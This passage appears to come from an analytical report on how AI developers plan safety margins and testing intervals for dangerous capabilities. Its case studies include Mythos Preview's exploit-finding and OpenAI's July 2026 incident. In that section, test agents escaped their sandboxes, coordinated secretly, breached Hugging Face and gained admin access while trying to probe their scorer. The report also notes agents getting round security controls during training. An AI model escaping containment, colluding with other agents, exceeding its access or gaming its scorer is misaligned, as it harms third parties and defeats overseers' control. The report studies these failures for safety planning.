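In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards. It had not shown that the model had passed the threshold, but it activated ASL-3 because its tests could no longer rule this out. Gap analysis worked here because Anthropic had listed the danger, its tests picked up the change before release, and the safeguards were ready. In October 2024, Anthropic could not have known exactly when it would need them, but its plan began at least seven months ahead and allowed for that uncertainty.

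Anthropic also made the target slightly easier to reach. On 14 May, shortly before the activation, it changed a footnote about which attackers ASL-3 security had to stop. The policy had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state. The new footnote excluded sophisticated insiders in general, as well as state-compromised ones. Anthropic calls this a minor revision, and it may be right, since a skilled spy on the staff is among the hardest attackers to stop. But a developer can close a gap by lowering the target as well as by improving the safeguards, and the chatbot company's table would show 5 of 5 in both cases.

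The plan also relied on steady progress. An earlier version of the policy called for tests with enough buffer to give warning before models had grown sixfold in scale. In its October 2024 review, Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish this buffer, because it could not predict that far ahead with confidence. It used rough predictions instead and judged the risk to be minimal while capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale. It said it might need quantitative predictions in future.

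### Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026

Progress was less smooth with Mythos Preview, which saturated many of Anthropic's biology and research tests. Anthropic saw signs early in training that the model would be very capable, and for the first time it held a 24-hour review of a model's behaviour before letting staff use it widely. Internal use began on 24 February 2026, the day the third version of the Responsible Scaling Policy took effect.

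In tests, the model found zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws that a program's makers do not yet know about, in major operating systems and web browsers. It also worked out, without human help, how to exploit them. On 7 April, six weeks after internal use began, Anthropic announced that it would not make the model generally available. It gave access to a few organisations that maintain important software and allowed them to use it only for cybersecurity work.

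The Responsible Scaling Policy did not require any of this, according to a footnote in the system card. The card lists the dangers the policy covers: known and new chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by a misaligned model, and the automation of research in fields such as weapons and AI. The list does not include cyberattacks. Anthropic concluded that catastrophic risks under the policy remained low, so a gap analysis based on the policy alone would have given it no reason to withhold the model.

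Anthropic had been testing for it anyway, with standard sets of hacking puzzles and an exercise in attacking the Firefox browser. Its separate compliance framework for regulators also covers foreseeable risks such as a billion dollars of damage, which a large cyberattack could certainly cause. Still, the decision to withhold the model seems to have been a matter of judgement. On 2 April, five days before the announcement, Anthropic had revised its policy to state more clearly that it could choose to take steps the policy did not require, such as pausing development. It used that freedom well here, but an outsider cannot tell from the policy what Anthropic will do about the next capability that the policy leaves out.

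OpenAI's framework did have thresholds for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches the higher one, Critical, if it can find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal. Mythos Preview's results on browsers and operating systems look at least close to meeting the first criterion. At OpenAI, the same model's cyber capability would have counted as a listed one that arrived early or in a jump, and the framework would have specified what to do next.

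### How far ahead Mythos Preview was

The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. The institute also tested it on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. One range, The Last Ones, takes 32 steps, and the institute estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it.

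| Model | Average steps completed, out of 32 | Complete takeovers in 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 |
| Mythos Preview | 22 | 3 |

As in the earlier arithmetic of all-or-nothing tasks, counting steps gave a warning that counting complete takeovers did not, because the previous model already got halfway. With only ten attempts, though, three successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

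The simulated network was also easier to attack than most real ones, because nobody was defending it and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had a way in, but could not say how it would do against good defences. But the model's performance was still improving when it reached the institute's limit of 100 million tokens, so an attacker who used more tokens might get further.

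Mythos Preview failed to complete a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes that the institute has also reported three completions in ten attempts by the version Anthropic gave its partners in April. Some of the first published comparisons had used an earlier checkpoint, which was about as good at hacking as OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Testing a model before its training ends gives a developer more time to prepare, but the result may understate the capabilities of the model it eventually releases.

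Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index and compared the April version with the trend since early 2025. That version was seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of three to thirteen months. GPT-5.5 was three months ahead, with an interval of one to five months.

Suppose a developer had expected this level of skill on the date the trend implied, and had scheduled twelve weeks of work on safeguards to finish by then. When the model arrived seven months early, the developer would still have been about four months from starting that work. Even at the bottom of the interval, three months early, the model would have arrived a week before the work began. At the top, the developer would have been ten months from starting.

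Most of those benchmarks measure how well a model exploits known flaws. It is less clear whether Mythos Preview was much better at finding new ones. Among 21 notable organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had put up to $100 million of credits into its programme for partners, and Epoch AI points out that older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending.

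Results from curl, a widely used program for transferring data, support this doubt. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw "no evidence" that it was better at finding problems than earlier tools. The maintainer knows the code well and the assessment is fair, but curl is a very hard test. Its code is among the most heavily audited in the world, and its maintainers had reportedly already used several AI scanners on it, so few flaws may have been left to find. The result also has little bearing on exploitation, where the evidence for a large advance is strongest.

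### General improvement or practice at hacking

Anthropic attributes the new skills to general improvement in the model, but there is a reasonable case that it trained the model to hack, whether or not that was the main cause. Hacking suits reinforcement learning very well because checking whether an attack worked is much easier than devising one, and the internet has a vast amount of software to practise on. A company that already trains models to write code in simulated computers would need to change fairly little to train them to attack code. Mythos Preview's gains were largest in hacking, substantial in software engineering and smaller in most other areas, as one would expect from targeted practice.

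All of this evidence is circumstantial, since only Anthropic knows what it trained the model on. Writing code and breaking it draw on many of the same skills, so a general advance in programming could produce a similar pattern.

The answer affects how much warning a developer could have. If the skills came from targeted practice, the people who added hacking tasks to training would have known months ahead that something might change, even if loss and benchmark scores showed no sign of it. A framework could require them to tell the safety testers whenever they add tasks in a dangerous field, which would take almost no effort. If the skills came from general improvement, nobody made a decision that could serve as a warning, and the developer has to test every stronger model for every danger it can think of.

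It also affects how long the restricted release could protect anyone. Copying a training method costs other developers less than building a much larger model. If practice was the main cause, Anthropic's partners probably had less time to repair their software before other models caught up.

### The break-in at Hugging Face, July 2026

Three months after the Mythos announcement, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the models' hacking ability with ExploitGym. The test gives each agent, a model working by itself with software tools, a program with a known flaw that it must exploit to retrieve a hidden string. OpenAI had left out the safeguards its products use so that the scores would measure the models' full ability. To contain the agents, it used sandboxes, isolated virtual computers without general internet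 access. The sandboxes could still reach an internal service that supplied software packages. The agents used this service to exchange messages, and then found a way through it to the internet.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined what the agents did and why. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Many had impossible tasks, because nobody could exploit the flaw in question. They had worked out how to calculate the hidden strings but believed that the scorer would also check how they got them. The agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how they got the strings, so they gained nothing from the attack.

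METR's investigation was partly independent. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, but they used about $400,000 worth of free access to its models, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. Because there was so much material, they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. The main facts agree with what OpenAI published, so these limits matter more for the account of the motives of the agents under investigation.

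The break-in followed two months of warning signs, which OpenAI set out in a technical report.

| Dates in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 to 26 May | Left each other notes on the package service and reached the internet through it | An internal team noticed some of this |
| 26 to 27 June | Gained administrator access to the service and probed the research network | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
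| 4 to 7 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | Rebuilt the service, closed the routes it knew of and resumed testing |
| 8 to 13 July | Set up a new message board, reached the internet again and broke into Hugging Face | Did not detect the break-in |
| 19 to 20 July | Gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters | Stopped the test and connected the activity with Hugging Face |

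Hugging Face announced on 16 July that somebody had attacked it. The next day OpenAI, a customer, asked whether the attack had affected its own data. Three days later, OpenAI found evidence that its agents were involved. By then the agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They had also been able to read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's own systems, including credentials for its security monitoring, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

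### Had OpenAI planned for weaker models?

OpenAI's models seem to have exceeded its containment plans, at least in part. The METR investigation did not cover this planning, so the evidence comes mostly from the company. Its technical report explains that the controls balanced security against usefulness according to OpenAI's "understanding of the threat at the time", and that some needed strengthening given what the models could do. A sandbox that holds against some attackers may still fail against more capable ones. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the company had tested the sandbox. The agents escaped by combining several previously unknown flaws in the package service.

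A developer runs a hacking test to find out how capable a model is, but the sandbox must be strong enough to contain that capability before the test begins. The developer can build the sandbox for a much stronger model than it expects. Or it can start with a few agents and little computing time and expand only if nothing odd happens, whereas OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents.

The number of agents mattered because the test scored each one separately. Together they reached milestones that, according to Wijk and colleagues, they could not have reached alone. Some put their own task at risk by running experiments to get information for the others. Even with a perfect score for each agent, OpenAI would have learned little about what hundreds of them could do with a shared message board. Hacking was on OpenAI's list of dangers, but the test measured the capability of one agent, m, while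 the sandbox had to contain the capability of a large group, c.

The tests also lacked safeguards other than a stronger sandbox. OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. It ran them on the work it considered riskiest, which was internal use of its frontier models and its main training runs, but had not extended them to these tests. When OpenAI later tried its current monitors on the records, it found that they would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Adding ChatGPT's standard instructions and software also made the models over a hundred times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym tests. Those additions might distort a measurement of capability, but monitoring can be added without doing so.

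Ordinary gap analysis would have found this gap in June, whatever anyone believed about the models, if it had included the row "monitoring covers every test of hacking ability". The plan also failed partly because staff had an alert on 27 June but still let the test continue.

The impossible tasks were foreseeable too. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. In June, a month before the break-in, Epoch AI had reported an estimate from the benchmark's makers that only 60% to 70% of the vulnerabilities in it would let an attacker run code of their choice. OpenAI could have removed the impossible tasks or given agents a way to report them.

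OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* gave the company little reason to look for such gaps. It requires safeguards during development only at the Critical level, and OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the break-in, as High. The other model, which did most of the damage, was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. Because the framework mainly controls release, it has little effect on models that stay inside the company, as the prototype did when it caused the damage.

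People who follow these risks closely disagreed about how surprising the break-in was. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators called it "an absolutely wild incident". But The Stack cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had been warned its training approach could lead to a breakaway hacking incident, after earlier tests showed that models could escape their environments. If that report is accurate, someone had anticipated this kind of event, even if not its scale.

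OpenAI's records also show that a model can get practice at hacking from training tasks that nobody designed for it. The first agent to probe the package service, on 8 May, was filling in a spreadsheet and could not open some links. Others needed a missing file of protein data. None had been given a hacking task, but they tried to get round a security control because it was in their way. OpenAI found at least one case in which training gave a high reward to an agent that had exploited a flaw to copy the answer. Such cases make it hard to distinguish targeted practice from general improvement.

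### Astra and OpenAI's new rules

OpenAI applied its framework more strictly to its next model, Astra. On 7 August, after a few days of tests, it announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It treated this uncertainty as sufficient reason to act, as Anthropic had in May 2025. Unlike Anthropic, it did not yet have all the safeguards in place, so it paused any work on Astra that did not meet the stricter security requirements.

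OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, it began to monitor all reinforcement learning and testing with tools, and for Astra it monitored every use of tools. It estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the work it monitored. If an alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

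On 1 September, less than four weeks after the first announcement, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model met the Critical threshold, the first to do so. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that the company planned to release the model broadly but at first limit its strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers. Delay could substitute for preparation because OpenAI still controlled the weights and was willing to hold up its own research. The break-in had also just shown OpenAI what could go wrong, and it is hard to know whether the company would have paused so much work otherwise.

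OpenAI also concluded that its framework was too narrow and promised to revise it to cover training as well as release. Later in September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers be required to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* listed containing models during research as the first stage of protection, ahead of internal use and public release. These changes address the July failures fairly directly, but they came after those failures, and the next one may involve something other than a sandbox.

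### Weaknesses in cryptography, December 2026

On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had discovered flaws in some of the cryptographic methods that internet security relies on. Each company made its discovery independently, while testing models it had not released. The flaws are mathematical, so they have always been there. The companies had told the US government promptly and consulted it on what to disclose. They named no algorithms and are keeping their methods secret. They do not consider the weaknesses an immediate threat to the public. The newer post-quantum standards, which NIST chose to withstand quantum computers, do not have these weaknesses.

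Both companies test what their models can do in cryptography before release, so they found the weaknesses by looking for them. An earlier public sign came in July, when Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that researchers using Mythos Preview had found improved attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and on a deliberately weakened version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, but the weaknesses the companies announced a little over four months later did.

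The two companies' published thresholds did not clearly cover this capability. OpenAI's definition of Critical, as it stood in August, describes attacks on computer systems and does not mention cryptography, and neither do the dangers discussed in Anthropic's April system card. A model that finds a flaw in a cipher has not necessarily attacked anything, so it could remain below OpenAI's threshold while enabling someone else to attack many systems. The companies were testing for this capability even though neither text listed it, and the same had been true of hacking at Anthropic in April. They are now increasing safeguards on both commercial and internal models to stop those models from helping anyone develop such attacks.

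Those safeguards cannot repair the cryptography. In the earlier cases, a developer could protect people, at least for a while, by withholding or containing its own model. Here the flaws are in other people's systems, and Anthropic and OpenAI point out that American laboratories are not the only ones doing research. Withholding a model therefore protects people only until someone else finds the same mathematics. The gap closes when users replace the old algorithms.

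Many organisations already had that replacement in their target profiles because they were preparing for quantum computers, which could break much of today's cryptography. They had set their deadlines with that threat in mind. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected to take several years to finish moving their own systems. They now intend to finish in the first half of 2027, less than seven months after the announcement, with critical systems done sooner. The work itself hasn't changed, so an organisation that knows where it uses the old algorithms can bring its plan forward. An organisation that never made that inventory has to make it first.

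This is some of the best evidence in the four cases for gap analysis. The target "we can replace our cryptography if it fails" covers failure from any cause, including causes the planners did not imagine, whereas "we will be ready when quantum computers arrive" covers the same work but ties the deadline to the wrong event. Outsiders cannot yet judge how serious the weaknesses are, and a single announcement does not show that the companies will meet their new dates.

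### What four selected cases can show

These four cases can't show how often plans fail. All four became public because something notable happened, and developers seldom publish accounts of tests that went as expected. For each model that exceeded a plan, many others may have stayed within one. The four cases also leave out some known failures of the same kind. Axios reported that Anthropic and Meta both disclosed, after the Hugging Face attack, that their own models had hacked real systems during pre-release tests.

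These cases show that a developer can prepare for a listed danger and act before it has proof, and that it can withhold a model for a reason its policy does not cover. Listing hacking as a danger did not protect OpenAI in July, because its safeguards did not cover the place where the harm began. One example is enough to establish each point, but it can't show how another developer would behave, especially since Anthropic and OpenAI are larger and more closely watched than most.

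The three cases from 2026 also all concern computer security, and a surprise in biology might take much longer to confirm. All four cases came to light because somebody noticed them, so they exclude any dangerous capability that no tester has looked for and no user has revealed.

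## How large a safety margin would absorb a jump?

A developer that can't forecast a jump can still leave room for one by setting the alarm level well below the level it considers dangerous. The distance between the two levels is the safety margin.

### The arithmetic of a margin

The illustrative calculation below measures capability in months of normal progress, so a model six months below the danger level would reach it in six months if progress stayed normal. Let T be the time between tests, L the preparation time, J the size of a jump and M the safety margin.

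In the worst case, a test finds the chatbot company's model just below the alarm level, so nobody acts. By the next test, the company has made T months of normal progress and a jump has added J months more. Its model is now T + J months above the alarm level. If the company stops development at that point, it stays below the danger level as long as

M ≥ T + J

If it continues development while it builds the safeguards, it makes another L months of progress before they are ready. It then needs

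M ≥ T + L + J

Suppose the company tests every three months and needs nine months to build a full set of safeguards. The table gives the margin for no jump and for jumps of 7 and 13 months, which are Epoch AI's central and upper estimates of how far Mythos Preview was ahead of the trend in hacking.

| Size of the jump | Margin if development continues | Margin if development stops at the alarm |
|---|---|---|
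| None | 12 months | 3 months |
| 7 months | 19 months | 10 months |
| 13 months | 25 months | 16 months |

A company that ignored jumps would choose a margin of 12 months. After a jump of seven months, the model could be ten months above the alarm level at the next test, and two months below the danger level. If the company continued development, the model would pass the danger level with seven months of work still to do. The company could avoid this by continuing development for two months and then pausing it for seven. After a jump of 13 months, however, the model would already be four months past the danger level by the next test, and pausing could only keep it from going further.

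The smaller margins are therefore safe only for a company that will really stop, and Anthropic has withdrawn its earlier unconditional commitment to do so. What the company has to stop depends on the danger. If the worry is misuse by customers, it can hold back the release and keep training. If the worry is theft, or a model that breaks out of a test as OpenAI's did in July, it has to stop training or testing the model.

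The formula also assumes that tests are accurate, that results arrive immediately, and that only one jump occurs before the safeguards are ready. If weak elicitation makes a model look four months less capable than it is, the margin has to be four months larger.

Even a generous margin may fail eventually. If each release has a 5% chance of overshooting it, the chance of at least one overshoot in eight independent releases is

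1 − 0.95⁸ ≈ 34%

To keep the total at 5%, the company would have to reduce the chance for each release to about 0.6%. The releases may not be independent, because the company may use the same flawed test for all of them. The total would then be lower than 34%, but the overshoots would tend to occur together.

### The numbers developers have published

Anthropic published testing intervals and a safety margin in 2023, and Google DeepMind (2024) also published intervals. Their current policies, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), rely much more on judgement.

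| Policy | When the developer tests or reports | Size of the margin |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Tests after every fourfold rise in effective compute, and every three months | A sixfold rise in effective compute |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Tests after a fourfold rise, or six months of improvements made after pretraining | Informal estimates |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Reports on risk every three to six months, and sooner for much stronger models | No figure |
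| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | Tests after every sixfold rise, and every three months of fine-tuning progress | "Adequate" |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Tests before a new frontier model's first release, and again after important changes | No figure |

Effective compute is roughly the compute a model would have needed if training techniques had not improved. Anthropic made its sixfold buffer larger than the interval between tests so that training could continue safely during testing. Increases in compute multiply, so a model whose effective compute grew fourfold between tests would have only a factor of 1.5 left in the buffer. That factor had to cover both the training during testing and any jump.

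In an example in Anthropic's current policy, effective compute grows ninefold in a year. At that rate, the sixfold buffer equals about ten months of growth, and the factor of 1.5 that remains after a fourfold rise equals about two. If the test due every three months came before the fourfold rise, nearly seven months of the buffer would remain. Under its 2023 rules, Anthropic would have paused at the alarm unless the safeguards were ready, so it could have absorbed a jump equal to somewhere between two and seven months of growth.

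Under the same policy, if a jump went past the danger level, Anthropic would immediately lock down access to the model's weights, and its senior executives would meet to consider deleting them. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. That promise is useful because a company that needs revenue from next quarter's model to pay its bills can't really stop.

Developers also have to turn a margin into a test score. To test whether a model could copy itself and survive without human help, Anthropic chose tasks that were simpler than the real thing. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, and passing half the tasks would trigger the alarm. On the five example tasks Anthropic gave, a model with a 10% chance of success on each attempt would trigger the alarm about 77% of the time, even though it would still be far from reliable. But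 it is hard to tell from such a rule whether the alarm is set a factor of two, six or twenty below the danger level.

Anthropic dropped the sixfold figure in October 2024, when it admitted that it could not confidently predict the right buffer. It also lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six. It had completed its latest tests three days late, and it had found that the shorter schedule made teams put the frequency of tests ahead of their quality. In the formula, the change adds three months to the required margin. It could still be an improvement if rushed tests had been understating models' capabilities by more than three months of progress.

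Google DeepMind sets an "alert threshold" for each "critical capability level", a level at which a model could bring severe harm. The alert should go off when a model might reach the critical level before the next full assessment. If progress speeds up, the company can test more often or move the threshold. The margin is therefore adjustable, but it is defined to cover only the time between tests and any jump in that time. If safeguards take longer than that to build, the company has to start building them before the alert or hold something back when the alert comes. It would hold back the release, because the framework requires safeguards against misuse before an external release but not for further development.

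Other companies have published testing intervals. According to METR's December 2025 comparison of policies, Microsoft looks for signs of dangerous capabilities at least every six months. Naver, a South Korean internet company, aims to test every quarter, or sooner if performance rises sixfold.

### A margin required by the European code

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the EU's code of practice that covers the most advanced models, requires a margin "appropriate" to the risk but leaves its size to the developer. The margin must allow for improvements after the assessment, abilities that testers failed to bring out, and people getting round the safeguards. The formula above covers the first and, with an extra term, the second. It doesn't cover the third, because a failed safeguard can leave a gap even when the model's capability matches the forecast.

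Signatories must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier they have reached so far. They can give a range or a probability distribution, and must explain their assumptions. A distribution is more useful than a single date. Suppose a developer thinks the next tier is most likely 18 months away, but sees a 10% chance that it will arrive within eight. If the safeguards take nine months to build, the developer has to start now, and even then there is a 10% chance that they will be at least a month late. The forecast may well be wrong, as earlier ones have been, but with a distribution the developer has to state how uncertain it is.

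Before placing a model on the market, a signatory gives the European AI Office the details of its margins and the foreseeable conditions under which its case for proceeding would fail. The Office can then question a margin that looks too small, but the European Commission's text sets no number to compare it with.

### Testing during training

A jump between two releases may be a gradual rise within one training run. Suppose the chatbot company trains a model for three months, and the model improves as much as models normally do in ten months. If the company tests only the finished model, it needs a margin of ten months, even if it stops as soon as a test raises the alarm. If it tests at ten evenly spaced points and the improvement is steady, the model gains about one month of progress between tests, so a margin of about one month is enough.

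This works only if the rise is gradual. In the small models that Baherwani and colleagues studied, a simple copying skill appeared between two neighbouring checkpoints. If all seven extra months arrived that suddenly, the company would still need a margin of more than seven months, however often it tested.

Tests on unfinished models can also give scores that are too low, as happened with Mythos Preview. Anthropic warned in 2023 that a model partway through training has not had all of its fine-tuning, which can be slow and expensive, and that its performance may not rise evenly with compute. Anthropic planned to do some fine-tuning at each test and rely on the buffer to cover the rest.

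Developers can test more often if they start with quick tests. METR quotes Microsoft's policy of running an initial assessment during pretraining, after pretraining and before deployment, then testing more deeply any model that shows frontier capabilities. The European Commission's text suggests several triggers for lighter tests, including elapsed time, training compute and changes in what users can do with the model. The last trigger matters when a company gives new tools to a model it has already assessed, because no training run prompts a new test.

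### How long safeguards take to build

Preparation time can add more to the margin than a large jump does, but measured figures are hard to find. Anthropic's statements about its ASL-3 safeguards give a rough idea. In September 2023, Anthropic wrote that it was preparing them and that the requirements might become relevant "in the next year or two". It activated them 20 months later, in May 2025, and was still building them seven months before that.

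The longer period probably overstates the building time because it includes months when the work was not urgent, and the shorter one understates it because it starts when the work was already under way. If the true figure lies between them, a company that tests every three months and wants to absorb a seven-month jump without stopping would need a margin of 17 to 30 months. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company took steps to implement the safeguards although its most recent model at the time, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not require them. Starting early seems to have mattered more than the exact size of the margin.

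Some safeguards take much longer to prepare than others. OpenAI extended its monitoring for Astra within weeks, but Anthropic guessed in 2023 that protecting the next level of models from theft by states would take new security research and "multiple years of advance planning". With two years of preparation, the margin in the example rises to 34 months. It therefore makes sense to calculate a separate margin for each safeguard and begin the slowest ones first.

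### The cost of an early alarm

With a larger margin, more models will set off the alarm while they are still harmless. If the company releases a model every three months, about eight models in a row will fall between the alarm level and the danger level with a 25-month margin, and about four with a 12-month margin.

This has already happened at Google on a small scale. According to ConductAtlas' *Cyber Alert Threshold Disclosure*, Gemini 3.1 Pro, like Gemini 3 Pro before it, reached the company's alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the critical level. A margin is supposed to work like this. But after the first alert, a second one adds little, and the developer needs a finer measure to know whether the next model is closer to the critical level.

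False alarms do the most harm when a company responds by switching on safeguards that affect every user. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that an earlier version of the filters Anthropic uses against weapons requests added 23% to computing costs and refused 0.38% of ordinary traffic. At that rate, a service with ten million requests a day would refuse 38,000, presumably most of them harmless. The newer filters substantially reduce both the computing costs and the refusals, so acting on an early alarm would do less harm.

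A company can also make its response narrow and reversible. When Anthropic activated ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4, it aimed the filters at a limited set of weapons-related tasks and said it might remove or adjust the protections if the model proved to be below the threshold. Anthropic would still lose the money and staff time it spent building them, but users would not have to live with them indefinitely.

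Using two alarms would reduce the burden further. In the example with a seven-month jump, the company would begin to build safeguards 19 months below the danger level and switch them on ten months below it. Users would then bear the burden for ten months instead of up to 19. If a jump set off both alarms at the same test, the company would have to hold the model back until the safeguards were ready.

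Google DeepMind took a step in this direction in April 2026, when it added "tracked capability levels" below some of its critical levels, with safeguards proportionate to the lower risk. The new levels cover weapons of mass destruction, AI research and misalignment, but not yet cyberattacks. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, welcomes them but objects that the framework still depends on the company's own judgement, with limited outside accountability.

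After four false alarms, staff may also take the fifth less seriously, and someone may suggest moving the alarm threshold. Google DeepMind allows this if it judges that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable. In 2023, Anthropic required new tests and a revised policy, approved by its board, before training could resume.

Moving an alarm is reasonable if better evidence shows that the danger is further away than the company thought, but a company with a product waiting also has a commercial reason to move it. Board approval is a sensible check on this, but it can slow improvements to the tests. By October 2024, according to the changelog in Anthropic's current policy, the company's best tests were changing too often for the board to approve each one in advance. One compromise would let testers improve their tests freely but require outside approval for any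 change that lets a model proceed when the old test would have stopped it.

### Jumps with no known limit

J is the least certain quantity in the formula. The 13-month figure is the upper end of the uncertainty about one model's hacking skill, and it is weak evidence of how large the next jump could be, or of jumps in biology.

A short record of past jumps is weak evidence for choosing J. If a company sets J equal to the largest jump it has seen in n models, and the next jump comes from the same process as the earlier ones, the chance that the next jump exceeds J is 1/(n + 1). After four models, that is 20%. The company would need 19 models to reduce it to 5%, and about 155 to reach the 0.6% that keeps the total risk over eight releases at 5%. At one release every three months, 19 models would take almost five years. Training methods would change so much in that time that the first models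 would be a poor guide to the last.

The size of a jump may also have no reliable upper limit. If a new training method could add three years of progress at once, the company in the example would need a four-year margin. Many models already on the market would probably be above that alarm level, so the company should start building the safeguards now, without waiting for a test result.

Faster progress would also require a larger margin, because engineers don't build safeguards faster just because models are improving faster. If the pace of progress doubled, three months between tests and nine months of preparation would use up 24 months of margin instead of 12. Allowing for a seven-month jump as well, the company would need 31 months instead of 19. Anthropic treats such a doubling as a capability threshold if automated research plausibly causes much of it. But a company that learns of the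 doubling only when it crosses that threshold has already begun to lose margin on every other danger.

Measuring the margin in compute doesn't avoid these problems. Anthropic meant effective compute to include better training methods, and planned to track it through measures such as loss. But GPT-4o and o3 had roughly equal loss and very different abilities, so a developer that waited for loss to indicate a fourfold rise in effective compute might have had no reason to test o3. Anthropic's 2025 policy, as METR quotes it, counted fine-tuning and other later improvements in calendar time because the company had no more precise way to measure them. This guarantees periodic tests, but abilities could still advance much further than normal in the six months between them.

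No margin of any size helps with an unlisted capability, which has no danger level to measure down from.

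## Do current frameworks cover capabilities that nobody listed?

A framework could still help with an unlisted capability if it made the developer search for new dangers and act on the findings. Critics see current frameworks as checklists, so they doubt that the frameworks can do this.

### The case against checklists

A checklist gives people an incentive to complete its items. Suppose the chatbot company has eight safety testers and four listed dangers, and assigns two testers to each danger. Each pair has a test to run, a deadline and a manager who will ask for the result. Nobody has a deadline for finding a fifth danger, so the testers put off that search whenever they are busy. At the end of the year, the company can truthfully tell its board that it completed every test, and the board will feel safer even if a fifth danger has grown and increased the risk.

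An incomplete list of capabilities does little harm if everyone remembers that it is incomplete. The more serious objection is that people stop looking for other capabilities once they have finished the list.

Anthropic has criticised its own policy on similar grounds. In October 2024, it stopped relying on tests specified in advance, explaining that they "may miss emerging risks". It now also considers a fixed list of controls for future models "overly rigid".

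*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the problem to older standards. Standards bodies wrote most of the AI-specific ones for narrow systems, which do one kind of task. A hospital that buys software to find tumours in X-rays can write down the intended use and list the likely errors. That list may be nearly complete, because the software will not develop unrelated abilities such as writing computer viruses. A general-purpose model's uses are not limited in this way, so the assessor also has to consider misuse. The paper reports that most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically.

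They class this as a shortcoming in implementation, meaning people broadly agree on what to do but don't do it. Gap analysis can fix this kind of problem. A company can add "we have listed the ways people could misuse this model" to its target profile and give someone the job of making the list.

The criteria for acceptable risk are harder to fix. In American aviation, the chance of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. That limit applies whatever the cause, including faults that nobody foresaw. AI developers mostly use capability thresholds as a proxy for risk. Ziosi and colleagues object that these thresholds show that harm is possible but often don't account for outside circumstances, such as who wants to cause it.

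For example, suppose ten groups a year try to use a model for an attack, and each has a 1% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 10%. If a war raises the number of groups to forty, the chance rises to 33%. The model has not changed or crossed any threshold, so the gap analysis would give the same result.

The baseline can also move. Developers increasingly judge a model by how much risk it adds, but they use different baselines, including human performance, their own previous model and competitors' models. Ziosi and colleagues cite Alaga and Chen's warning about a "boiling frog" dynamic, in which total risk rises unnoticed, as it could with a series of open-model releases. They also cite Mökander and colleagues, who warn that when a scheme sorts systems into categories, companies may exploit the definitions to avoid stricter rules.

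The more serious objection, that a list can crowd out a wider search, is plausible but unproven, because Ziosi and colleagues collected unsolved problems and did not measure how often this has happened. Lists also have clear benefits. For example, one more row on monitoring tests of hacking ability would have exposed the gap behind OpenAI's break-in in July.

### NIST's clauses on unknown risks

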